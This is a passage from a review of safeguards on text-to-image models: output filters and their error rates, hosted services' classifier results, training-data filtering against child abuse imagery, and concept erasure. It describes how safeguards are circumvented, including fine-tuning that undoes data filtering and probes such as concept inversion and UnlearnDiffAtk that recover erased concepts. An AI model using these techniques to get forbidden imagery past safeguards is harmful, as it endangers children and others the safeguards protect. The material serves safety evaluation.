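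Most of these faults come from a short list and a crude measure of similarity. An operator could have added violence to the list, or changed a threshold, without altering the generator. So the analysis is strong evidence against this filter but weaker evidence against filtering in general. The dilution problem is harder to fix, because it affects any filter that reduces a picture to one vector and compares it with fixed concepts.

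### The argument for open documentation

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But hiding them gave little protection, since a list of plausible words was enough to recover them. It also kept people who built applications on the model from seeing that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a violence filter of their own. A hidden list could also conceal political censorship.

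Rando and colleagues apply a standard rule of computer security, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They want developers to document their filters, keep a public list of known failures and provide a contact for people who find new ones. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public 12 days after announcing a controlled release for researchers, and it added the filter to the research version only three days before the public launch. Rando and colleagues still think that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any filter on the output.

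Calls for documentation have since had some success in child safety. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that performance figures like those in the card help organisations decide where to set a threshold and when to involve a human reviewer. The card also showed that the main detection signal flagged only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Other developers of such classifiers still don't publish model cards.

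A developer may hesitate to publish its classifier's misses for fear of criticism or legal liability. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding the misses doesn't reduce them. The 61.3% figure supports their argument, because a customer who saw only an average miss rate would not know which children the classifier was failing.

### From fixed concepts to written policies

Later image filters use classifiers trained on labelled pictures, rather than only comparing each picture with a short list of words. These classifiers learn which visual details separate a harmful picture from a harmless one that resembles it. They can make finer distinctions than CLIP's general measure of similarity, but only for the categories in their training data, so adding a category requires new examples.

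Classifiers matter more for generated pictures than for uploaded ones. Services find known abuse images among uploads through hash matching, which compares each file with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so hash matching is likely to miss it. OpenAI uses hash matching for known material and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for new material among uploads.

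The most flexible filters are multimodal language models, which take text and pictures as input. An operator gives the model a picture and a written policy, and the model checks whether the picture violates it. LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2 work this way, and LlavaGuard also gives a category and a reason for its decision. A policy can include exceptions that are hard to express as a single vector, such as allowing nudity in a medical diagram or blood in a historical battle scene. It can also cover a harm before anyone has collected thousands of labelled pictures of it.

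Such a model does not always follow a policy it has not seen before. Ghosh and colleagues, working with text alone, found that filters adapted better to new categories when they were also trained to keep a conversation on an assigned topic. They also note that the original ShieldGemma, a text filter, handles one policy at a time, so it must run several times to check for several kinds of harm. A large model that examines every picture needs far more computation than the 17 comparisons in Stable Diffusion's filter, which is one reason to run lighter checks first.

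### What small error rates mean at scale

In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the filter had a false-alarm rate of 2%. At a rate of 1%, a filter that still catches 95% of the harmful requests would stop 950, miss 50 and block 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of its blocks would still be mistakes. To make even half of the blocks correct, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

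A second filter can reduce either the misses or the false alarms, depending on how the operator combines the two results. The table's figures are based on the assumption that both filters have the same error rates and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
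| Two filters, either one can block | About 998 | About 2 | 19,880 |
| Two filters, both must agree | About 902 | About 98 | About 100 |

An operator that filters both prompts and finished images can choose a different blocking rule for each category of content and change it later. It makes sense to block child sexual abuse material when either filter flags it, but to block political satire only when both do.

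Account records help by showing which accounts are more likely to send harmful requests. Suppose that among accounts that have already triggered many blocks, one in ten requests is harmful instead of one in a thousand. Out of 1,000 requests from these accounts, the same single filter correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 9, so about 91% of its blocks are right. A service can therefore be much stricter with these accounts without inconveniencing many innocent people.

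According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If 4 billion requests had the same proportions as the example, a single filter would miss 200,000 harmful requests a week and block about 40 million harmless ones. The real proportion of harmful requests may be quite different, but at this scale, changing the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point affects about 4 million requests a week.

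Better classifiers can reduce false alarms with few additional misses. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports an early evaluation of OpenAI's new child-safety classifier on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that the classifier sent 48% fewer images to human reviewers and found nearly as many abuse images. The share of reviewed images that showed abuse therefore roughly doubled.

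### What hosted services run now

OpenAI has used text and image classifiers on its current line of image generators since the March 2025 launch described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). These generators can also transform pictures that users upload, so the filters have to check uploads as well. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, had checks on the request, the generator's input and the finished picture. A multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies does the last two. Images 2.5, released in September, has the same sequence of checks and adds a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture to detect malicious edits. Such an edit may be apparent only when the two are considered together, since a holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothes are both ordinary on their own.

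The card for Images 2.0 shows how much each check contributed. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts written to break its rules. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 violated the policy. The image check caught 598 of these (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). At least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%), so 27 would have reached the user. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 pictures. The actual number is only a little higher, so the checks mostly fail on different pictures, and an operator gains a good deal by using both.

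A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that users see more harmful pictures, because the rate also depends on how the generator behaves. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, which reasons before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture. In this mode, 6.7% of pictures violated the policy, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The two checks together caught only 87.5% of the violating pictures, perhaps because the obvious cases no longer reached the checks. In both modes, violating pictures that the checks missed made up a little under 1% of all the test pictures.

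OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5. The table shows some of them for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated in the same way as the earlier figure of about 5% for all categories combined.

| Category of test prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
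| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

For sexual content, the safeguards blocked nearly nine in ten prompts, and almost no violating pictures reached the user. This is the best evidence for filtering in either card, since Stable Diffusion's filter was built to stop sexual content. In the other categories, most prompts led to a harmless picture, so the safeguards had less to block. The percentages are consistent with a test in which one of 193 sexual prompts and seven of 245 prompts about wrongdoing produced a violating picture that the user would have seen. A few pictures more or fewer would change either estimate considerably, but the gap between 0.6% and 22% is probably too wide to be chance. It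 may exist because it is harder to judge whether a picture helps someone commit a crime than whether it shows nudity.

Google publishes less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content. The model's safeguards include filtered training data, further training with human feedback, and "safety filtering" in the product. Google says it keeps refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, but it gives no rate for either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that can edit video, mentions "advanced production filters". According to APIYI, Google tightened its rules on pictures of people and copyrighted material in February 2026, after launching its Nano Banana 2 model,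 which led to more rejections for customers.

People who run an open-weight model with its developer's filter usually have no reason to report how often the filter fails. A hosted service could measure on its own traffic how often its filters miss harmful content and how often they block harmless content. OpenAI's two cards report only on prompts written to break the rules, and neither gives a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless requests ChatGPT blocks for each harmful one it stops.

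## The case for keeping the concept out of the training data

Erasure and filters both start from a model that has already learned the concept. Supporters of training-data filtering want to prevent the model from learning it at all. If the concept is missing from the weights, attackers cannot find an input that brings it out, and users who download the model cannot recover it by switching off a filter. If the developer filtered the data before the first release, users also have no earlier version that learned the concept to go back to. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) make this argument for open-weight models and expect changes made during training to outlast defences that run alongside the weights. Researchers have argued the same about language models.

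Child-safety groups apply the argument by asking developers to keep images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human make this recommendation in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), and a 2025 checklist from Thorn extends it to video and audio. Stability AI commits to this separation in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also pledged to follow the Safety by Design guidelines, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). Even some researchers who work on erasure accept part of the case, including Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, who developed UCE and call data filtering a "natural first step".

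### Why removing the illegal images is not enough

The guidelines cover ordinary photographs of children and lawful images of adults because a generator can combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data, an ability called composition. A model that has learned what teapots and knitted wool look like can draw a knitted teapot, even if no training picture shows one. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention lets the same region of a picture use the vectors for both words, so the shape can come from one and the texture from the other. Users value this ability because they often ask for pictures of things that have never existed. But it also means that a model may be able to produce new abuse images even if the developer removed every such image from the dataset.

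Thorn calls composition "a real risk" in its review of the programme's first year, and warns that general filters for adult content can miss signals specific to abuse images. In a case study on Thorn, the non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) says Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusually dangerous because its training data contained abuse images, and also explicit pictures of adults alongside harmless pictures of children.

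Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. The non-profit LAION withdrew the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion after a Stanford report found child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the report, praised the work but said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

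To block a composite concept, a developer has to remove at least one of its parts from the training data. The most cautious choice is to remove all images of people. The developers of GLIDE, an early generator that Creţu and colleagues discuss, did this and then could not get the model to draw a person with any prompt. Few customers want a generator that cannot draw people, so in practice developers choose between removing adult sexual content and removing images of children.

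### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI removed sexually explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion v2. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not have both children and sexually explicit content, so developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". The developers used a classifier that scores how likely each image is to be explicit. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, a strict setting that removes many harmless images to catch more of the explicit ones. The card still describes the filtering as only a partial remedy.

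The computing time needed to train Stable Diffusion 2 is uncertain. Gandikota and colleagues put it at about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but they cite the model card for version 1.4, and a copy of the version 1 card on Replicate lists the same number for that model. Version 2's own card lists 200,000 hours, under a heading that still says version 1. Either figure is far more than most researchers could afford for a single experiment.

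The filtering had a limited effect. Gandikota and colleagues report that, on the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's. This is a 48% reduction, compared with 83% for ESD-u. Some of the remaining 417 may be fairly innocent, since such detectors also count feet, bellies and armpits, which a model can learn from beach photographs that a pornography filter would keep.

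The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the data, because Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time. Users complained that the new model no longer imitated popular artists, and many assumed that the company had removed the artists' work. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque attributed this change to how the model encoded text, and the drop in explicit content to the data. If a new encoder could make an artist's style much harder to produce, it may also have affected how much nudity the model produced.

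Some users accused Stability AI of censorship, and others reported worse pictures. The company then loosened the filter. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes version 2.1 as version 2.0 with further training on the same dataset, this time with a cut-off of 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. Mostaque had told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back into the model, since adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. He meant to reassure them, but the ease of adding content back is also the main objection to data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models.

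### How much the data matters

Friedrich and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training the same generator several times, changing only the training images. They began with nearly 8 million images, of which a classifier flagged 1.2% as unsafe, a label that covered nudity, violence, weapons, hate and several other categories. One version of the dataset left out the flagged images, and two others repeated them until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to produce unsafe pictures.

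| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Models trained on the filtered data produced about a fifth fewer unsafe pictures than those trained on the original data. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe, so filtering the training data made a difference only when someone was trying to get unsafe content.

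The 16.6% that remained after filtering is a problem for the claim that a model cannot produce what it never learned. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images in the training data. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged and retrained the model, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. By ruling out other causes, they concluded that the model was composing unsafe pictures from safe ones. However, the classifier that judged the pictures may have wrongly flagged some of them. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were presumably cruder, it flagged around 30% of those from the model trained on filtered data, which suggests that malformed pictures can trigger it.

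Filtering the training data worked best for nudity and sexual content, the concepts that matter most here. The amount of both in the generated pictures closely followed the unsafe share of the training data, while the amount of hate and self-harm did not. This is probably because a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a hateful scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects.

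The benefit of filtering the training data was also less durable than the argument for it implies. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, none of which any of the four classifiers flagged as unsafe. This raised the unsafe rate of the model trained on filtered data from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained the safest of the models trained on about 8 million images, but the gap between it and the model with the most unsafe training data shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

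### Measuring how hard a concept is to reach

Creţu and colleagues tested the other option, removing children from the data and leaving the rest. To measure how much protection this gives, they defined a game between a model's developer and an adversary, like those cryptographers use to define the security of a code.

1. The adversary alters the model, for example by fine-tuning it, or leaves it as it is.
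2. The adversary chooses a strategy for writing prompts, then draws one prompt and one starting grid of noise.
3. The model makes a picture.
4. A judge decides whether the picture shows the unwanted concept. If it does, the adversary wins.

The judge can add conditions, such as requiring a photorealistic picture or the likeness of a particular person. An adversary would never win against a perfectly secure model, but nobody can test every prompt with every grid of noise, so Creţu and colleagues ask how many attempts the adversary needs.

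Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability r. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 minus that. The query count, Q, is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If the success rate r is 0.30, eight attempts give 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.942, which is just too low, and nine give 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.960, so Q = 9. Halving r roughly doubles Q. A defence would have to reduce r to about 0.3% to raise Q to 1,000.

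The adversary's total time is the time it takes to alter the model plus Q times the time it takes to make and check one picture, where Q is the number of pictures the adversary has to make. A developer could require this total to exceed, say, 20 years. Users of a hosted service usually cannot alter the model, so the developer would have to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, altering the weights successfully would have to take about as much effort as training a new model.

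Generating abuse material is illegal even for research, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed children from the training data but kept glasses, which represented sexual content. They chose glasses because these, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child.

### Finding the images to remove

Developers cannot pay people to check billions of pictures, so they rely on automatic detectors to filter them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, vision-language models, keyword lists for captions, and combinations of these. They tested the methods on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a larger collection of pictures with faces.

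The best method combined a vision-language model with a long list of words for children. It found 93.9% of the child images in the CC3M sample, but it also flagged 35.0% of the images without a child. The best caption-only method found 58.8% of the child images, and the best image-only method found 87.9%. If 7% of the images in a dataset of two billion showed children, a detector that finds 93.9% would miss more than eight million of them.

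Creţu and colleagues used this method to filter both collections. It removed 27.2% of CC3M, but only about 7% of the images in CC3M show children, so roughly three in four of the removed images showed no children. It still missed about 9,800 child images. On LAION-Face, it found only 87.3% of the child images and missed about 519,000. A better method existed for LAION-Face, but it relied on slow commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process all 34 million images.

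### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection. They used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models and kept the settings, starting weights and order of the data the same, so that differences between the models would come from the filtering. 1,135 people rated the pictures through an online platform, with at least three raters per picture. The researchers counted an attempt as a success for a rater if that rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

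| What the adversary did with the filtered model | Query count, CC3M | Query count, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a range of prepared prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Used a program that refined the prompts automatically | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned the model on 1,000 images of children | One more than for the unfiltered model | The same as for the unfiltered model |

A query count of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of attempts succeeded, even though the filter had removed about 94% of the child images. Fine-tuning the model for 16 minutes on one graphics processor undid nearly all of the protection. The fine-tuning images showed children in general, so the model still had to combine "child" with "wearing glasses" by itself. The researchers also taught the models the likenesses of three real children, and filtering made no significant difference in that test. The test was small, and five members of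 the team judged the pictures because the researchers thought it unethical to show them to outsiders.

Filtering did help in one way that the query counts don't show. The children in successful pictures looked about seven and a half years old on average with the unfiltered models, about 15 with the filtered models, and about 10 or 11 after fine-tuning. A picture of someone who might be 17 or 19 is a doubtful success, so the query counts would have been higher if only pictures of clearly younger children had counted.

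Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect large commercial models even less, because a bigger dataset leaves more child images behind. The lower counts for LAION-Face fit this prediction, but they could also be due to its higher proportion of child images, which was about 2% after filtering, compared with about 0.6% for CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe images matters more than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, 20.6% of generated pictures were unsafe when the set held 8 million images, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. If this also holds for images of children, a larger dataset would not in itself weaken the filter, and a better detector would be worth paying for.

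The models were also much weaker than commercial ones, producing pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels after about five days of training on four processors. Creţu and colleagues argue that they were good enough to measure the relative effect of filtering, since the unfiltered models drew recognisable children. The stand-in is harder to defend because glasses are a small addition to a face and the pictures mostly showed faces, so this combination may be easier for a model to produce than the one the filter is meant to prevent. The researchers acknowledge that the results for the two could differ.

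Data filtering was also tested on its own. On a hosted service, each extra attempt gives the prompt and image filters another chance to catch the request, so even a modest increase in the number of attempts needed has some value.

### A concept the model had never seen

These results might only show that the detectors need to improve. To find out what perfect filtering would achieve, Creţu and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose a concept they judged to be absent from its training data. The concept was Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character from games released in November 2022, a few months after the model. For this concept alone, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could stand in for a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

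The researchers tried the character's name and 20 written descriptions as prompts, five times each, and never got a picture of the character. This is the study's best evidence for data filtering, because most users of a hosted service can only write prompts.

After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, the model showed the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The researchers' account does not suggest that they had to teach it that combination separately. They wondered whether the name had helped, since it contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", so they repeated the test with the letters shuffled into a meaningless word. When they trained only the denoising network, the model could produce the character but could not reliably add glasses. When they also trained the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures showed the character with glasses.

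A single character is a narrow test. Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data presumably included many cats and cartoon animals, so the model needed to learn only what made this character different. A concept with no close relatives in the training data might be harder to add. But most of the concepts developers want to filter out do have close relatives there. A model trained without images of children still learns what people look like, and removing everything related to a concept would ruin the model for other purposes.

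### What else the filter removed

Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for 50 pictures each of a playground, a woman and a mother. The filtered LAION-Face model produced far fewer recognisable playgrounds, probably because that collection contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playground pictures are children's. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss, since more than half of that collection has no people in it.

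After filtering, mothers looked about 12 years older in the CC3M model's pictures and about 9 years older in the LAION-Face model's. The LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women and mothers, and fewer photographs. A second filter with fewer false alarms corrected some of these changes, but it made playgrounds harder for the CC3M model to produce, which the first filter had not done.

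Hardly any of this showed up in standard quality scores. In most comparisons, an overall measure of how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones did not change significantly after filtering. Friedrich and colleagues used similar overall scores to report that filtering caused no measurable loss of quality. In the basic version, their filter removed only 1.2% of the images, compared with more than a quarter in the study of child images, so it probably did less damage. But an average over thousands of varied prompts could still hide the loss of a few related concepts.

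## Is an erased concept gone or only harder to reach?

An erased model may still be able to generate the concept, which is the same objection that researchers who favour erasure raise against prompt and image filters. If the prompt "church" now produces a meadow, the edit may have destroyed the model's ability to draw churches, or it may only have cut the connection between the word and that ability. In the second case, some other input would still produce a church.

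A model that draws a meadow when prompted for an erased concept may still be able to draw that concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. Researchers therefore use probes, which try to bring the concept back without changing the model's weights. A probe can change the words of the prompt, the vectors that represent them, the unfinished picture or the starting noise.

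### Other words and learned vectors

Ring-A-Bell compares the text vectors of prompts that mention a concept with those of similar prompts that don't. The difference gives a direction that represents the concept, and the program searches for unusual wordings whose vectors point the same way. It doesn't need access to the erased model, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk uses the model's weights to work out which changes in wording bring the model closer to producing the concept.

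In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, on a model from which ESD had removed churches. Ring-A-Bell brought churches back in 14% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 66%. AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against such attacks. Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against either method, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8% of cases against AdvUnlearn and 10% against STEREO.

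In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) searched for input vectors, instead of words, that made an erased model draw the erased concept. They used textual inversion to learn a vector for each concept from a few example pictures. This technique, which they call concept inversion, requires the model's weights but doesn't change them. They tried it on seven erasure methods, all they knew of for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Five of these, including ESD and UCE, change the weights. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model during generation.

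A classifier recognised an erased object in an average of 9.89% of pictures when the prompt named the object, and in 57.94% when the prompt used the learned vector instead. For two celebrities, recognition rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. Fifty people also rated how closely pictures matched an erased artist's style on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

These averages make erasure look weaker on ordinary prompts than it was, because the two steering methods left the object recognisable in 23% and 29% of pictures. For the five methods that change the weights, recognition of objects rose from about 3.5% with ordinary prompts to 50% with the learned vectors, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. With Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses the model's attention to the concept's name, the learned vectors recovered neither churches nor springer spaniels, but petrol pumps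 returned in 80.4% of pictures. Some of the models that resisted concept inversion also drew unrelated things badly.

Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure gives "a false sense of security" because it acts like a hidden input filter. The edit blocks the concept's name and similar prompts, but the model can still draw the concept in response to a different vector. They also found that vectors learned on an erased model produced the concept in the original model. This suggests that the vectors use an ability the two models share rather than a quirk introduced by the edit.

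*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested the transfer in the opposite direction, from the original model to the edited one, using ten everyday categories such as airplanes and ships. In models edited with ESD, vectors learned on the edited model brought the category back in 91.1% of pictures, while vectors learned on the original model did so in only 41.2%. For UCE, the figures were 90.4% and 35.7%. Erasure had therefore blocked many of the vectors that worked on the original model, but a new search on the edited model found others.

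In another test that supports the same conclusion, they made small random changes to the example pictures before learning vectors on the original model, which shifted the vectors slightly. Success against ESD rose from 41.2% to 74.0%, and against UCE from 35.7% to 54.2%. Success against Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, barely rose from 12.4%, but vectors learned on the Receler-edited model itself succeeded in 56.0% of pictures.

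Users of a hosted service can normally type only words, so they can't use attacks that need a learned vector. But these attacks still test what an erased model can draw, regardless of who can run them.

### Could the learned vector have supplied the concept?

Unless the probe could not have supplied the concept itself, recovering an erased concept does not show that the model retained it. Textual inversion might supply the concept, because Gal and colleagues designed the method to make a model draw things absent from its training data, such as one particular teapot. The vector it learns contains only a few hundred numbers, too few to store a detailed picture, but it can specify one as a combination of features the model already draws. A vector might produce a church by combining towers, arched windows and stone walls, even if the model had lost the concept of a church.

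In one of two controls for this, Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on four film characters with unmodified Stable Diffusion. Two, Sonic and Miles Morales, appear many times in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images. The other two, Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, appear rarely or not at all. Textual inversion worked much worse for the rare characters.

For the other control, Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits and left all the zeros out of one model's training data. Textual inversion then produced worse zeros with that model. This is the right comparison, since the two models differ in whether they ever learned the concept. But the paper presents both controls as example pictures, without success rates. The controls make it likely that the erased models retained something, but they don't show how much of the rise to 58% came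 from the models and how much from the vectors.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the picture, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely whatever the input, so a model still steered towards a church draws the nearest thing it can. Two of the researchers, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had helped develop both ESD and UCE, so they were partly testing their own work.

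Researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing ten kinds of object and three artists' styles, one at a time. They then used four kinds of probe to check whether the erased concepts remained.

1. **Searching for an input.** They used textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk.
2. **Giving visual context.** The erased model either filled a hole in a picture of the concept or finished a picture that the original model had begun.
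3. **Adding noise.** The program added extra random noise after each denoising step, so that generation could wander into pictures it would otherwise miss.
4. **Tracing the edit.** They made the erasure gradually stronger and looked at what the model drew instead.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. In the column for half-made pictures, the original model had completed 10 of the 50 denoising steps. The last column covers concepts the model was supposed to keep, so higher figures are better.

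| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Half-made picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

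All five methods seem to erase the concept when tested with a plain prompt. Textual inversion recovers it more often from UCE and ESD-x, which edit only the cross-attention layers, than from gradient ascent and STEREO, with ESD-u in between. Lu and colleagues classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closer to destruction.

Gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to other concepts. The "unrelated" concepts for each model were the other 12 in the set. The unedited model scores about 78% on these, and both methods lowered that score by about a third. That loss is too small to explain the 0.6% that textual inversion achieved against gradient ascent. If the model had only become worse at everything, textual inversion should still have worked fairly often.

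Resistance to one attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to others. RECE repeatedly erases the vectors that still produce the concept after UCE's edit. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it only 7.2% of the time, but textual inversion brought the concept back in 58.2% of pictures. STEREO resisted both attacks, yet when given partly generated pictures to finish, it completed the concept in 21.2% of cases after 10 steps of generation and 3.2% after 5.

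STEREO's two figures also show how much the probe itself contributes. The original model has already begun to draw the concept, and the concept appears more often when that model does more of the drawing. But a partly drawn picture isn't enough by itself, since the model edited by gradient ascent received the same kind of input and rarely completed the concept. UCE completed it in 42.7% of cases after only 5 steps, which is fairly good evidence that its edit left much of the ability in place.

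The figures for added noise are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each test and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. With a plain prompt, the concept appeared in 3.6% of the ESD-x model's pictures. If 24 independent attempts each had that chance, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. The attempts were not fully independent, and CLIP may not always have picked the right picture, but the 30.7% in the table could come from the extra attempts rather than the noise. In a few cases, added noise did bring back a church after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

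The inpainting test, in which the model fills a hole in a picture, is missing from the table because its recognition score covers the whole picture. The hole took up only about a fifth of the area, so the classifier could often recognise the object from what was left. The unedited model scored 77.7% and UCE 69.1%, but gradient ascent scored 61.7% even though what it put in the hole made little sense. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector method, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although the visible brushwork around the hole may have helped.

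Tracing the edit gave weaker evidence for the distinction between destroying a concept and avoiding it. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one substitute for the concept, while ESD produced a variety of pictures. This fits the idea that a destroyed concept is replaced by its nearest neighbour. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute, and that task vectors and STEREO don't fit neatly into either category.

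Lu and colleagues describe another probe on the project's website. A small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures, steers each denoising step towards it. This brought back traces of concepts even from models that had resisted other probes. But the classifier has learned the concept separately, so part of what appears in the picture may come from the classifier rather than the erased model.

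### Starting from noise instead of text

Some recent probes don't use the prompt. If the sampling program adds no further randomness, the same starting noise always produces the same picture. A researcher can therefore run the process backwards from a picture of a church to its starting noise, then give that noise and an empty prompt to a model that has had churches erased. If a church appears, the model can still draw one without any text describing it.

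Weng and colleagues did this with ESD, UCE and Receler, and the concept returned in more than 92% of pictures for all three. When the prompt included the concept's name instead of being empty, the rate fell but stayed above 50%. One would expect this drop if the edits mainly affect the model's response to the name.

However, the starting noise contains exactly as many numbers as the encoded picture, so it can carry the whole picture through the model. Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this by applying standard inversion, the method used in M-ErasureBench, to a denoising network with random weights, which had never learned anything. Inversion still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% of cases and a celebrity's face in 86%. All of that information must have come from the input pictures, so the high rates in M-ErasureBench are weak evidence that the erased models retained the concepts.

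The same group's earlier probe, *TINA* (2026), made this problem slightly worse. Each backward step needs the network's noise prediction for a latent that the program hasn't calculated yet, so standard inversion uses the prediction for the previous latent instead. TINA adjusts each latent until it is consistent with the network's prediction for that same latent, which makes the reconstruction more accurate. On the untrained network, it raised the false recoveries to 60% and 88%.

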